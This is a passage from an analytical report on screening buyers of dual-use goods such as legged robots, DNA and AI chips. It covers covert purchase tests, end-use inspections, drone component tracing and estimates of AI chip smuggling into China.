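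Dangerous buyers can read a vendor's published screening policy and go to another vendor. If many vendors phoned a random sample of customers a month after delivery and did not disclose the practice, these buyers would not know which vendors to avoid. But the public cannot hold a company to a secret policy.

### How much a declared purpose reveals

Sceptics argue that asking buyers about their plans is pointless when a product is general-purpose. Their argument has four premises:

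1. The product has so many lawful uses that a buyer with a forbidden plan can always name an innocent one.
2. Naming it costs the buyer almost nothing, because the seller cannot check it at the time of sale.
3. Dangerous and honest buyers will therefore give the same answers about equally often.
4. An answer that both groups give equally often does not help the seller tell them apart.

A screening question helps a seller identify dangerous orders only if dangerous and honest buyers tend to answer it differently. The seller updates the odds that an order is dangerous by multiplying them by a likelihood ratio, which is how often dangerous buyers give a certain answer divided by how often honest buyers give it. If 95 percent of both groups write "research" as their intended use, the ratio for that answer is 1 and the odds don't change.

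The third premise is false for careless or candid buyers. Boston Dynamics learned about the haunted house and the flash-bang grenades because the customers told it. The second premise also understates the risks of lying. A false signed statement can expose the buyer to legal action and gives the seller grounds to end the contract. A model provider can also check the statement against how the customer later uses the model.

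The argument is largely right about careful buyers, though. Avellar and Grunewald discuss comparing a chip customer's declared use with its line of business, which would flag a biology laboratory with an unusually large need for computing. They rate the method's effectiveness as "low" because a sophisticated buyer can set up or acquire a front company whose business would explain the order.

Even then, the argument applies only to the buyer's answer, and the seller has other evidence. The buyer's identity, affiliations, order quantity and requested modifications can all have likelihood ratios well above 1. Suppose dangerous buyers are eight times as likely as honest ones to ask for a reinforced mount on the robot's back, and five times as likely to share an address with a military institute. If the two facts are independent, finding both in an order raises the chance that the buyer is dangerous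 from 1 percent to 29 percent. That is enough to justify a phone call, though not an automatic refusal.

Avellar and Grunewald rate deeper checks on a customer's owners, executives and affiliations as "medium", one step above checks on declared use. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes ways to give cyber defenders early access to powerful AI models. Applicants for higher levels of access would state who will use the system and what for. Access could then expire once they finished the job.

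Buyers can fake the evidence for a stated end use, but this takes more work than writing "research" on a form. A front laboratory needs staff, premises and some publications. A buyer can hide the size of an order by splitting it, and can avoid ordering a gun mount by building one, though that takes time and skill. Checking this evidence therefore works best against buyers who are in a hurry or short of money.

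### What the seller gains and loses by refusing

A seller that cares only about money will refuse a flagged order if its expected loss from a scandal, q × t × L, is greater than its profit on the sale, m. Here q is the chance that the flag is right, t is the chance that any misuse becomes public and people trace it to the seller, and L is what that would cost the seller. With q at 14 percent, t at 5 percent and m at $600, refusal pays only if a scandal would cost more than about $86,000.

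Legal penalties add little to L for most small robots, because selling them rarely needs a licence. Damage to reputation could add much more. Unitree's share offering was expected to raise about 6.1 billion yuan, and a company in that position could lose far more than $86,000 from one damaging news story. But once the public has seen several armed robots from the same maker, another may add little to the loss. The formula also leaves out the harm to victims, which can be much larger than the seller's loss.

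When a maker refuses an order, its competitors gain. If a maker turned away all 1,914 flagged orders, it would lose almost 6 percent of its sales, and most of the lost customers would be honest laboratories and firms that could buy from someone else. If 70 percent of the dangerous buyers also found another source, the maker would lose the profit on all 266 of their orders but prevent only 80 of the purchases. Egan and Heim warn that US cloud companies could lose their most privacy-minded customers if no other country required identity checks.

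The benefits of one firm's checks go mostly to other people, so each firm has a reason to do too little. Car owners who buy Lojack, a stolen-vehicle tracker, likewise receive less than a tenth of its benefit. This helps to explain why companies that favour screening often ask for a law that binds everyone.

The law can make sellers liable for their customers' misuse. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should punish people who did not commit the misconduct but could have prevented it, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. For robot makers, how well liability works depends largely on displacement, meaning whether buyers who are turned away can get the same machine elsewhere, such as from a foreign website.

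Heavy penalties for missed cases can also make reports less useful. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006) models a bank that is fined for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting an innocent customer. Suppose 1 percent of transfers are laundering and the bank's judgment is right 90 percent of the time. A transfer the bank finds suspicious then has about an 8 percent chance of being laundering. If the bank reports only those transfers, investigators can focus on them. If fear of fines makes it report every transfer, each report has only a 1 percent chance of being right, and the reports don't help investigators choose which transfers to examine.

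Takáts found that US data fitted the model, since fines and reports had risen while prosecutions had fallen. He recommends lower fines and a fee for each report. But pressure on banks doesn't always make their reports less useful. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections and found that inspections increased reporting, and not only of low-quality cases.

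A robot seller already pays something like Takáts's fee, because it loses a sale whenever it refuses a customer. This should limit excessive refusals of profitable customers, but it protects small customers much less. If a closer look costs $500 and the profit on the order is $400, the cheapest response to a flag is to refuse the order without asking any questions.

### The costs to honest buyers

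Screening burdens honest buyers with refusals, delays and higher prices. Robot makers don't publish how many buyers they wrongly refuse, so most measurements of these burdens come from other fields. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on anti-money-laundering compliance, and customers presumably bear part of that expense. Drug controls also affected ordinary shoppers. When Mississippi began requiring a prescription in 2010 for pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine used to make methamphetamine, people with colds needed one too. Seizures of illegal laboratories fell by at least half, but the price of methamphetamine did not change.

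Screening keeps some honest people from applying. The National Research Council warns that fear of a false result could keep good candidates away from security agencies. A small laboratory that expects weeks of questions might likewise choose a less suitable robot from a vendor that asks none.

Excluding customers by nationality or affiliation is especially harmful because it affects so many people at once. Suppose 60 percent of dangerous buyers have ties to a certain country, compared with 20 percent of honest buyers. Such a tie triples the odds that an order is dangerous. But if the maker of the 33,294 robots refused everyone with such ties, it would turn away about 200 dangerous orders and 6,600 honest ones, or 33 honest orders for each dangerous one.

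Under Egan and Heim's scheme for cloud companies, a tie such as a director's current affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern could lead to a report to the government rather than an automatic refusal. This is a much better use of weak evidence. A company under commercial pressure may still find it simpler to refuse every customer with such a tie, and a private seller usually doesn't have to explain its refusals. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, argues that using companies as enforcers can help regulators who are short of resources, but that a badly designed system gives those companies unaccountable power.

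A right of appeal would reduce the harm from mistaken refusals at little expense, because the refused laboratory would do most of the work of collecting the new evidence that a second-stage check needs. It could send the seller its grant letter, its publications and the name of a colleague who already uses the robots.

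## What covert purchase tests found

In a covert purchase test, an investigator poses as a buyer the seller should question and records what the seller does. The investigator knows the buyer is false, so each completed sale can be counted as a screening failure. Vendors can't count these failures from their own records, which identify only the false buyers that staff noticed.

A test measures the detection rate only for buyers who resemble the tester. A seller fooled by a crude disguise would probably be fooled by a careful one too, but a seller that detects a crude disguise may still miss a careful one. A test that uses only false buyers also does not measure how often the same checks would turn away honest ones.

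### Twelve items from US sellers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, ran a covert purchase test from May 2008 to June 2009. Its staff incorporated a front company, gave it a website and a rented mailbox, and invented people to run it (Kutz, 2009, *Military And Dual-Use Technology*). They then approached US manufacturers and distributors for goods that foreign governments and terrorist groups had been trying to get.

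The testimony covers twelve items. The investigators bought ten of them for $14,335 in all and borrowed an eleventh. They decided against buying the twelfth, an oscilloscope, because of its price, but the seller confirmed that the sale would have gone through.

| Item | Price | What the seller asked for or checked |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered spark gap, a high-voltage switch with medical and nuclear uses | $735 | Form stating name and end use |
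| Oscilloscope | Over $7,500 | Credit card only |
| Accelerometer | $2,766 | End-user statement promising research use and no export |
| Ten line receivers (data-transmission parts) | $248 | No proof of identity, no description of use |
| Inclinometer (tilt sensor) | $548 | No check reported |
| Gyro chip for guidance and navigation | $3,146 | End-user statement; warned the buyer about export rules |
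| Two radio-frequency amplifiers | $227 | End-user statement |
| Infrared flag patches for uniforms | $78 | Name, card and address; skipped its own military ID check |
| Tactical vest | $2,417 | Military ID, which was fake; called the card company |
| Night-vision monocular | $3,600 | Signed reseller agreement |
| Two encrypted radios | Free loan | Copy of a driver's licence |
| Used F-16 engine computer | $570 | Driver's licence, end-user statement, public-records search |

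Five of the sellers collected a declaration of end use, and the investigators lied on the form. Real smugglers had done the same. Kutz describes two men who arranged to send spark gaps to Pakistan after claiming the devices were for medical use.

Two sellers did more than collect paperwork, but their checks had little to do with the risk. The vest distributor was reasonably concerned that the billing and shipping addresses differed, so it called the card company to check that the card was valid. It was, and the distributor shipped the vest. The seller of the engine computer searched public records for a person who did not exist and saw nothing suspicious. Neither seller tried to find out whether the company had a business need for the item.

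The night-vision purchase is the most relevant to robots. The distributor sold only to military and law-enforcement agencies, so the investigators asked to become a reseller. The distributor certified their front company, which could then have obtained a substantial number of monoculars. The radio distributor was also considering the front company as a reseller, and it offered the investigator a job selling its equipment on commission. A robot maker that questions retail customers but screens distributors less strictly would have the same weakness.

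None of these sellers broke the law, since export rules mostly don't restrict domestic sales unless the seller knows or has reason to know of a planned export. The inclinometer's manufacturer told GAO that the order had raised none of the government's red flags, and Kutz agrees. People later charged with supplying Iran had allegedly bought inclinometers from the same manufacturer in 2007.

GAO then mailed dummy versions of several items to a country known as a transit point for smuggled technology. The parcels left the United States without inspection, and officials said they could not search every package. Kutz concludes that the place to stop such exports is the original sale.

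The twelve successful purchases are strong evidence that a front company could get past ordinary sellers, several of which smugglers had already targeted. They do not establish a 100 percent failure rate among sellers, because the testimony does not report how many, if any, turned the investigators away, and GAO chose the goods for their sensitivity.

The consequences for the sellers were small. The maker of the flag patches stopped supplying the distributor that had skipped the ID check required by their agreement. The line-receiver distributor said it would consider controls on online orders, and the radio distributor admitted it should have been more careful. The accelerometer's manufacturer thought its paperwork was adequate.

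Nextgov's *Sensitive military technology easily bought and sent to foreign countries* (2009) quotes a critic who called the lack of any duty to check buyers "obviously not satisfactory". GAO suggested that restricting domestic sales could be key to preventing illegal exports, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Finds Gap in U.S. Export Controls*. A four-legged robot bought by a US front company today would be less tightly controlled than most items on GAO's list.

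### Thousands of emails to company-formation firms

The sellers in GAO's tests had no legal duty to check customers. Firms that set up companies for other people do have one, because international standards require them to collect proof of a customer's identity. The standards are meant to prevent untraceable shell companies, which have no real business and can hide their owners from investigators.

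Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested compliance with these standards in 2011 and 2012. Their team posed as 21 fictitious customers and sent 7,456 emails asking 3,771 firms in 180 countries for an anonymous company, according to EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*. Some of these customers appeared harmless, while others resembled corrupt officials, money launderers or people financing terrorism.

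The team randomly assigned customers to firms. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014) explains that this follows the logic of a drug trial. Because the groups of firms are otherwise alike, any average difference in how they treat risky customers must be due to the customers' profiles. GAO's test could not show this because each of its sellers met only one kind of buyer.

Firms did treat riskier customers differently, but not always more carefully. AJPS's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) summarises a part of the project with more than 3,500 emails. When an email suggested terrorism or mentioned the US tax agency, fewer firms offered an anonymous company, but fewer also followed the rules by asking for identity documents, so more must have refused or not answered. Many firms apparently ignored alarming customers, which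 protects the firm but leaves the customer free to write to another.

*Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2015) reports an experiment that randomly assigned six versions of the email, varying the reward, the law mentioned and the customer's risk. An offer to "pay a premium" made firms less likely to comply. A robot maker's sales staff face a similar temptation when a stranger wants ten machines quickly and doesn't haggle.

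Firms in tax havens obeyed the rules significantly more often than firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), which used data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries, also found OECD firms less compliant. It found a substantial number of firms willing to flout the standards. EGAP attributes the difference in compliance to how vigilantly governments regulate and audit their firms. If that is right, a vendor's home country is a poor guide to how well the vendor checks customers, and a new law on robot sales would achieve little without inspections.

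The team has since repeated the experiment. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) combines the results with a dataset of changes to countries' rules on financial secrecy and customer checks between 1990 and 2015. The comparison shows which countries adopted a rule and which have firms that follow it.

These experiments measure replies to emails, so they miss anything that happens later. A firm that offered an anonymous company in its first reply might still have asked for a passport before completing the paperwork.

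### Orders to gene-synthesis companies

Gene-synthesis companies, which make DNA to a customer's specification, are the closest parallel to vendors of hosted AI models, because the seller can examine both the customer and the content of each order. *Screening State of Play*, based on 18 interviews with providers and others in the field, describes the usual procedure. A provider verifies the customer's identity and link to a trusted organisation, and software compares the order with the DNA of known pathogens. If either check raises a concern, staff ask the customer for export licences or evidence of a legitimate purpose.

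The gene synthesis industry built much of this system after a covert purchase in 2006, when a reporter for The Guardian ordered a piece of smallpox DNA to a London flat. The publicity helped start a discussion that led five large providers to form the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agree on a screening protocol, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a separate research group.

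A much larger test followed in October 2023. Esvelt (2024) described it to a US Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*. With the FBI's approval, his team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered 1918 influenza virus DNA from 38 companies, and 36 shipped it. The customer used a pseudonym, had no ties to influenza research and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. The team did not make a live virus.

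Twelve of the 13 consortium members in the test shipped, according to ACSH, a science advocacy group, and one company asked for proof that a safety body had approved the work. That leaves 24 of 25 non-members that shipped, so the members, which had promised to check customers and orders, did barely better. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus* quotes the team's conclusion that "nearly all" the screening practices in use that month had failed.

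Critics disputed the method. A company could argue that it made no mistake, since its sale was legal and, as EBRC notes, a segment of a pathogen's DNA is generally harmless by itself. This is a fair defence of how the company screened the order, but a much weaker defence of how it screened the customer, whose stated employer had no laboratory in which to use the DNA.

Esvelt also has an interest in the result because he belongs to the team behind SecureDNA, a free screening tool. Several scientists quoted in Mother Jones' *The DNA of Deadly Pathogens Is Easy to Obtain* think he exaggerates the danger. One of them, the virologist Angela Rasmussen, says far fewer people could build such a virus than he suggests, though she still supports screening orders. They disagree with him about how much harm a missed order could do, which a purchase test does not measure.

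IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) reports that several unpublished tests also found inadequate screening across the industry. Its authors work for Sentinel Bio, a funder of DNA screening projects, and helped with one of the tests. They say the results remain private to avoid exposing weaknesses and to keep attackers from learning which companies screen. These reasons are sensible, but outsiders can't verify the findings.

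### What the DNA companies and regulators did next

Esvelt says that the industry's trade group has asked Congress for regulation because companies have nobody to tell them which researchers and projects are legitimate. The group's members also bear costs that other companies avoid. Before the 2023 test, James Diggans, who chaired the group's board, told Undark in an article republished by Mother Jones that a company gains "an unfair competitive advantage" by investing little in security. Two companies outside the group told the same reporter that they screened orders but declined to explain how.

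In April 2024 the US government published a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that said they screened. A company's own claim was enough to qualify. IFP reports that later tests found that some companies making this claim did not screen well enough. A robot or AI vendor's published policy is the same kind of evidence as those companies' claims.

The purchasing rule did have some effect, even abroad. IFP spoke to a German provider that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Universities and government agencies could put similar pressure on robot makers by buying only from those that check customers.

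In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision of the framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that the executive branch has designed a workable system for federally funded science and that Congress should extend it to other buyers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She attributes part of the US political momentum to industry support for binding rules, but warns that companies could gain too much influence over regulators.

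Cost is a weaker reason not to screen customers than it used to be. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, at equal or better accuracy. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add 7 to 20 percent. It would add 0.7 percent to the price of a $2,000 robot. Even a maker of cheap robots can therefore afford to look up a laboratory's publications and affiliations, although a phone call or site visit costs far more.

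### How far the results carry over

GAO's test is the best guide to how online sellers of small robots screen buyers. The prices were similar, the sales were domestic, and the sellers did not have to ask buyers anything. But the test is old, and a seller today can look up a company or an address in minutes. It also doesn't cover a maker like Boston Dynamics, which charges far more for a robot and discusses each customer's application. A front company could probably get through that discussion with some preparation, but GAO did not test this.

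The DNA result should worry robot makers more than model providers. A DNA company can check an order against a list of known pathogens, and a match is better evidence of purpose than anything in an order for a standard robot. Companies with that advantage still shipped 36 times out of 38, so a robot seller with only a name and a delivery address is unlikely to do better. Model providers have no such clear list either, since a photographer and a gunner can use the same tracking code. But they get many chances to notice a false customer, while a DNA company has to decide before it ships.

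Screening would have almost no direct effect at detection rates this low. In the earlier displacement example, vendors who caught 80 percent of dangerous buyers prevented 12 percent of misuse. If they caught only 2 in 38, as the DNA companies did, they would prevent less than 1 percent.

The DNA companies might have caught ordinary offenders more often than that, because a team of specialists designed the test. But the test's customer was not especially convincing.

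The shell-company experiment applies best to identity checks at cloud and model providers, which also deal with strangers by email and web form. It shows that firms may not ask for documents even when a rule requires them to. China's export licences for legged robots will create a similar duty in December 2026, but Chinese exporters will have less room to ignore it than company-formation firms had, because an exporter has to satisfy a ministry before it ships.

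### What a fair test of robot and AI vendors would measure

A test of robot, cloud or model vendors could borrow from a plan for testing DNA companies. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan to send orders through companies' normal channels, using customers with different attributes. EBRC planned to consult the companies and law enforcement on the design, and to brief them and others on any weaknesses through an anonymised report. EBRC (2025) later urged the US government to support such tests by trusted third parties.

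For robots, the tester could create four versions of the invented university laboratory that wants ten four-legged machines. One would be ordinary, one would share an address with a military institute, one would ask for a reinforced mount, and one would ask to become a reseller. The tester would assign the versions to sellers at random and record whether each seller asks about the end use, requests a document, or contacts the university for confirmation, which the sellers GAO tested did not do.

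The ordinary laboratory is as important as the suspicious ones because it shows how often sellers delay or refuse an honest buyer. Another version of the test could change only the professor's nationality. If refusals rose, sellers would be screening by nationality instead of by evidence.

If sellers question 60 percent of ordinary laboratories and 80 percent of suspicious ones, a covert purchase test needs about 80 sellers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Too few companies make legged robots for that, so the tester would have to include distributors or approach each seller several times under different names.

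The tester also has to decide when to stop. Stopping at a price quote costs little and wastes less of the seller's time, but it misses any check that staff make just before shipping. Completing the purchase includes those checks, but the tester then has to return ten robots.

Cloud and model accounts are cheaper to test, but a tester who presents a false identity document may commit a crime. To avoid this, the provider's management could authorise the test without telling the staff who review applications. For a trusted-access scheme, the tester could submit a laboratory's approval letter with a working phone number and see whether anyone calls it.

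After the account opens, the tester could send harmless requests that contradict the declared purpose. For example, a tester who registered for crop monitoring might ask about the walking software of armed robots. The tester would then count the days until the provider asks a question or restricts the account. If the provider never does either, its ability to monitor use has made no difference to that customer.

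Publishing each vendor's score would help honest customers and regulators, but it would also show dangerous buyers which vendors screen poorly. A tester can reduce this problem by publishing only the rates for each type of vendor, giving each vendor its own result in private, and testing again a year later. Vendors that failed would have time to improve, and the second round would show whether they had.

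## What inspections, tracing and trade records show

Governments check where goods went by visiting the declared end user. Investigators use serial numbers to trace hardware found with people who should not have it, and analysts compare customs records from before and after a restriction, or from both ends of a trade route. Covert purchase tests cannot show where real goods go because they end when the seller ships.

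Inspections, tracing and trade records each miss something different. An inspection can confirm that a machine is in the right building that day, but the owner can move it the next. Investigators can use serial numbers to trace a machine to its first buyer, but only if somebody recovers the machine. Customs records cover most declared trade, but they group goods into broad categories, and smugglers falsify their declarations.

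### Visits to the buyer

In a BIS end-use check, an analyst picks a transaction using shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports, and an officer, usually based at a US embassy, visits the buyer. A "favorable" rating means the buyer is following the licence and the export rules. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of diversion or another violation. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or had no office at the address.

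The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment, so the checks are mostly a way to find diversion after it has happened.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) gives the results of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. About 80 percent were favorable, 6 percent unfavorable and 14 percent unverified.

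The State Department runs a separate programme, Blue Lantern, for exports of weapons and other defence articles. It closed more than 350 cases in fiscal year 2025 and rated 27 percent unfavorable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The most common reason, in 55 cases, was a refusal to cooperate. In another 20, officials couldn't confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods. These findings are cause for concern but don't prove that goods were diverted.

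### Why the results are not a diversion rate

Officials choose transactions to check because they look suspicious, so the diversion rates of 27 percent for US arms exports and 6 percent for dual-use exports don't apply to all exports. Suppose a country's firms make 100,000 sales, of which 1 percent end in diversion. Skilled analysts might pick 500 sales to check, of which 20 percent end in diversion, and officers would then report a rate twenty times the true one. Better analysts would push the reported rate higher still, even if the trade itself hadn't changed.

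The checks can also miss diversion. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both before a visit, which gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare.

Blue Lantern's regional results show how unstable such rates are. In one year, the share of unfavorable checks fell from 41 to 22 percent in Europe and rose from 17 to 50 percent in South and Central Asia. South and Central Asia received only about 4 percent of that year's roughly 390 new checks, or around 16, so a few cases could account for the whole rise.

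BIS could estimate the true rate of diversion by checking some transactions chosen at random. If officers checked 1,000 random sales and found no diversion, they could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below about 0.3 percent. But this would use more than half of a year's checks, nearly all of them on honest buyers. A sample of 200 would take fewer checks, but finding no diversion in it would only put the rate below about 1.5 percent. Both figures assume that officers recognise diversion whenever they check a diverted sale.

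### What the auditors found

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong. BIS selected 642 of 9.35 million exports for these checks from fiscal year 2020 to 2024, or about one in 14,600. That ratio somewhat overstates the gap in inspections, because a large share of any country's exports are goods that don't need inspecting.

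BIS's handling of the 642 checks is more damaging. Ninety-nine were still open in its case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, covering goods worth $1.75 million, and BIS managers learned of this from the auditors. Staff were supposed to submit results for approval within five or ten days, but half of the other 76 cases had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list that triggers closer scrutiny of future licence applications.

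The Russia audit found that analysts had no common way of choosing targets. One searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back up to five years. Most of those interviewed did not know about or use the official targeting criteria. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". The lack of a common method makes the results even harder to compare from year to year. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded that BIS has no real way to measure how much the checks improve compliance.

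More staff alone may not fix this. GAO reported in June 2025 that BIS's funded positions had grown from 403 to 585 since fiscal year 2013, but that BIS had no long-term plan for the workforce it needs. An August 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress every year on end-use checks involving listed parties, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

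Official counts of violations are also unreliable for government arms transfers. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) reports that the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations by foreign partners in February 2025. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019, and GAO found that the department could not show it had determined whether most known incidents met the legal test for reporting. The number of reports therefore mostly reflects how the department processes incidents, rather than how much misuse occurs.

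### Drones and their parts

Small drones are the closest precedent for walking robots. They are cheap and sold mainly to civilians, and soldiers can arm them with simple tools.

In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, suspended its business in both countries. It said that its distributors had agreed not to sell to customers who clearly planned military use, and that it would drop any distributor who broke this commitment. The suspension ended DJI's own sales in the two countries, but both armies continued to use its drones in large numbers. Soldiers and volunteers could buy them from shops and resellers in other countries, where an order for a few camera drones did not clearly indicate military use.

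DJI's case shows that a robot maker can stop selling to a war zone almost at once, but to keep its products out, it would need to know what thousands of retailers' customers do with them.

Larger military drones also contain ordinary commercial parts. The weapons-tracing organisation Conflict Armament Research examined Iranian-made drones that Russia had used in Ukraine and reported in November 2022 that companies based in the United States had made 82 percent of the components it documented. The brand on a chip identifies its maker, but the chip may have passed through several distributors before ending up in a drone, so the figure does not show that those companies sold to Iran.

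To trace a component, investigators photograph its markings and ask the manufacturer who bought that item or production batch. They then ask the buyer who it sold the part to, and so on down the chain. The trace often ends at a distributor that sold the part in bulk or kept poor records. Many small parts have no serial number, and smugglers can grind the markings off those that do.

A complete robot should be easier to trace than a loose chip, because it has its own serial number and the maker knows which customer or distributor received it. But investigators examine drones that crashed or that soldiers captured, so they never see the ones that a seller's screening kept out of the war. They can use recovered hardware to prove that diversion happened and to identify the route, but not to determine what share of sales were diverted or whether screening reduced that share.

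### Comparing customs records

When a shipment goes from one country to another, customs offices in both should record it. If the importing country records far more than the exporting country, some exporters may have hidden what they shipped.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a gap in trade records for AI servers, the computers that hold advanced chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. Smuggling is probably the best explanation for most of the gap, though countries also differ in how they value goods, assign them to a country of origin and count those that only pass through a port.

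A sudden rise in trade with a third country is weaker evidence of diversion, because trade totals don't show whether the goods stayed there. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Some of these machines may have gone on to China, but companies were also building data centres in Malaysia, and buyers had reason to order before a planned US rule took effect.

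Company accounts also don't reliably show where chips end up. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* reports that China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from about 22 percent before the 2022 controls to 13 percent, while Singapore's more than doubled to nearly 18 percent. Singapore has few end users for that many chips, but Nvidia assigned sales by the customer's billing address, so chips billed to Singapore could have been installed legally somewhere else.

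Records of individual shipments are more convincing, but they cover much less. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS also found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, bundled into larger contracts. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the total, since it counted only chips named in the documents.

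An analyst needs a comparison group to isolate the effect of a restriction. Suppose exports of a restricted robot part to a country fall by 60 percent in a year, while exports of similar unrestricted parts fall by 20 percent because of a recession. Without the restriction, exports of the restricted part would have fallen from 100 to 80 rather than to 40, so the restriction cut them by at most half. The analyst would also have to subtract any increase in exports through neighbouring countries. This comparison is not yet possible for small robots, because China's controls on legged robots have not taken effect.

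### How many AI chips smugglers moved

Researchers have studied the diversion of AI chips more closely than any other recent case of diversion. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a single server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Estimates often count chips in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power.

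Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent remotely.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips allegedly diverted in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters most. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25 percent, a figure partly borrowed from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had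 confirmed 200,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2 million at 10 percent.

On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of black-market dealers by the number of chips each sells. Chinese law does not forbid reselling these chips, so dealers can advertise, and reporters have counted them. Epoch AI assumed that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer.

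| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, export side | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale side | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

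The agreement between these estimates is weak evidence because two of them build on the third. The think tank CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled the resale side of its estimate on the CNAS method. An error in how CNAS counted dealers would affect all three. The export side of Epoch AI's estimate depends less on CNAS, but two cases account for almost 90 percent of its allegations.

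Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of selling remote access to Chinese customers, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, but it came to light only because Nvidia counted the chips in its customer's buildings, which no robot maker is known to do with its own products.

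### Dummy servers

The other large case involves Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on its board, and two others with conspiring to send restricted servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

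According to the charges described in eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, Liaw and another defendant told executives at a Southeast Asian company what to order. Super Micro shipped the servers through Taiwan to that company, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and about $510 million worth went to China in three weeks in spring 2025.

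The conspirators allegedly kept dummy servers to show inspectors. Prosecutors said surveillance video showed workers using hair dryers to loosen the labels on real servers to put on the dummies, Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters. An inspector who compared the labels with the invoice would have concluded that every machine was present. Switching on a sample and reading the identification number stored in each chip would have been a much better test. The same is true of robots, because in a storeroom a shell with a serial plate looks much like a working machine.

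If the charges are true, questioning the buyer more carefully would also have achieved little, because a senior person at the seller was helping to write the buyer's answers.

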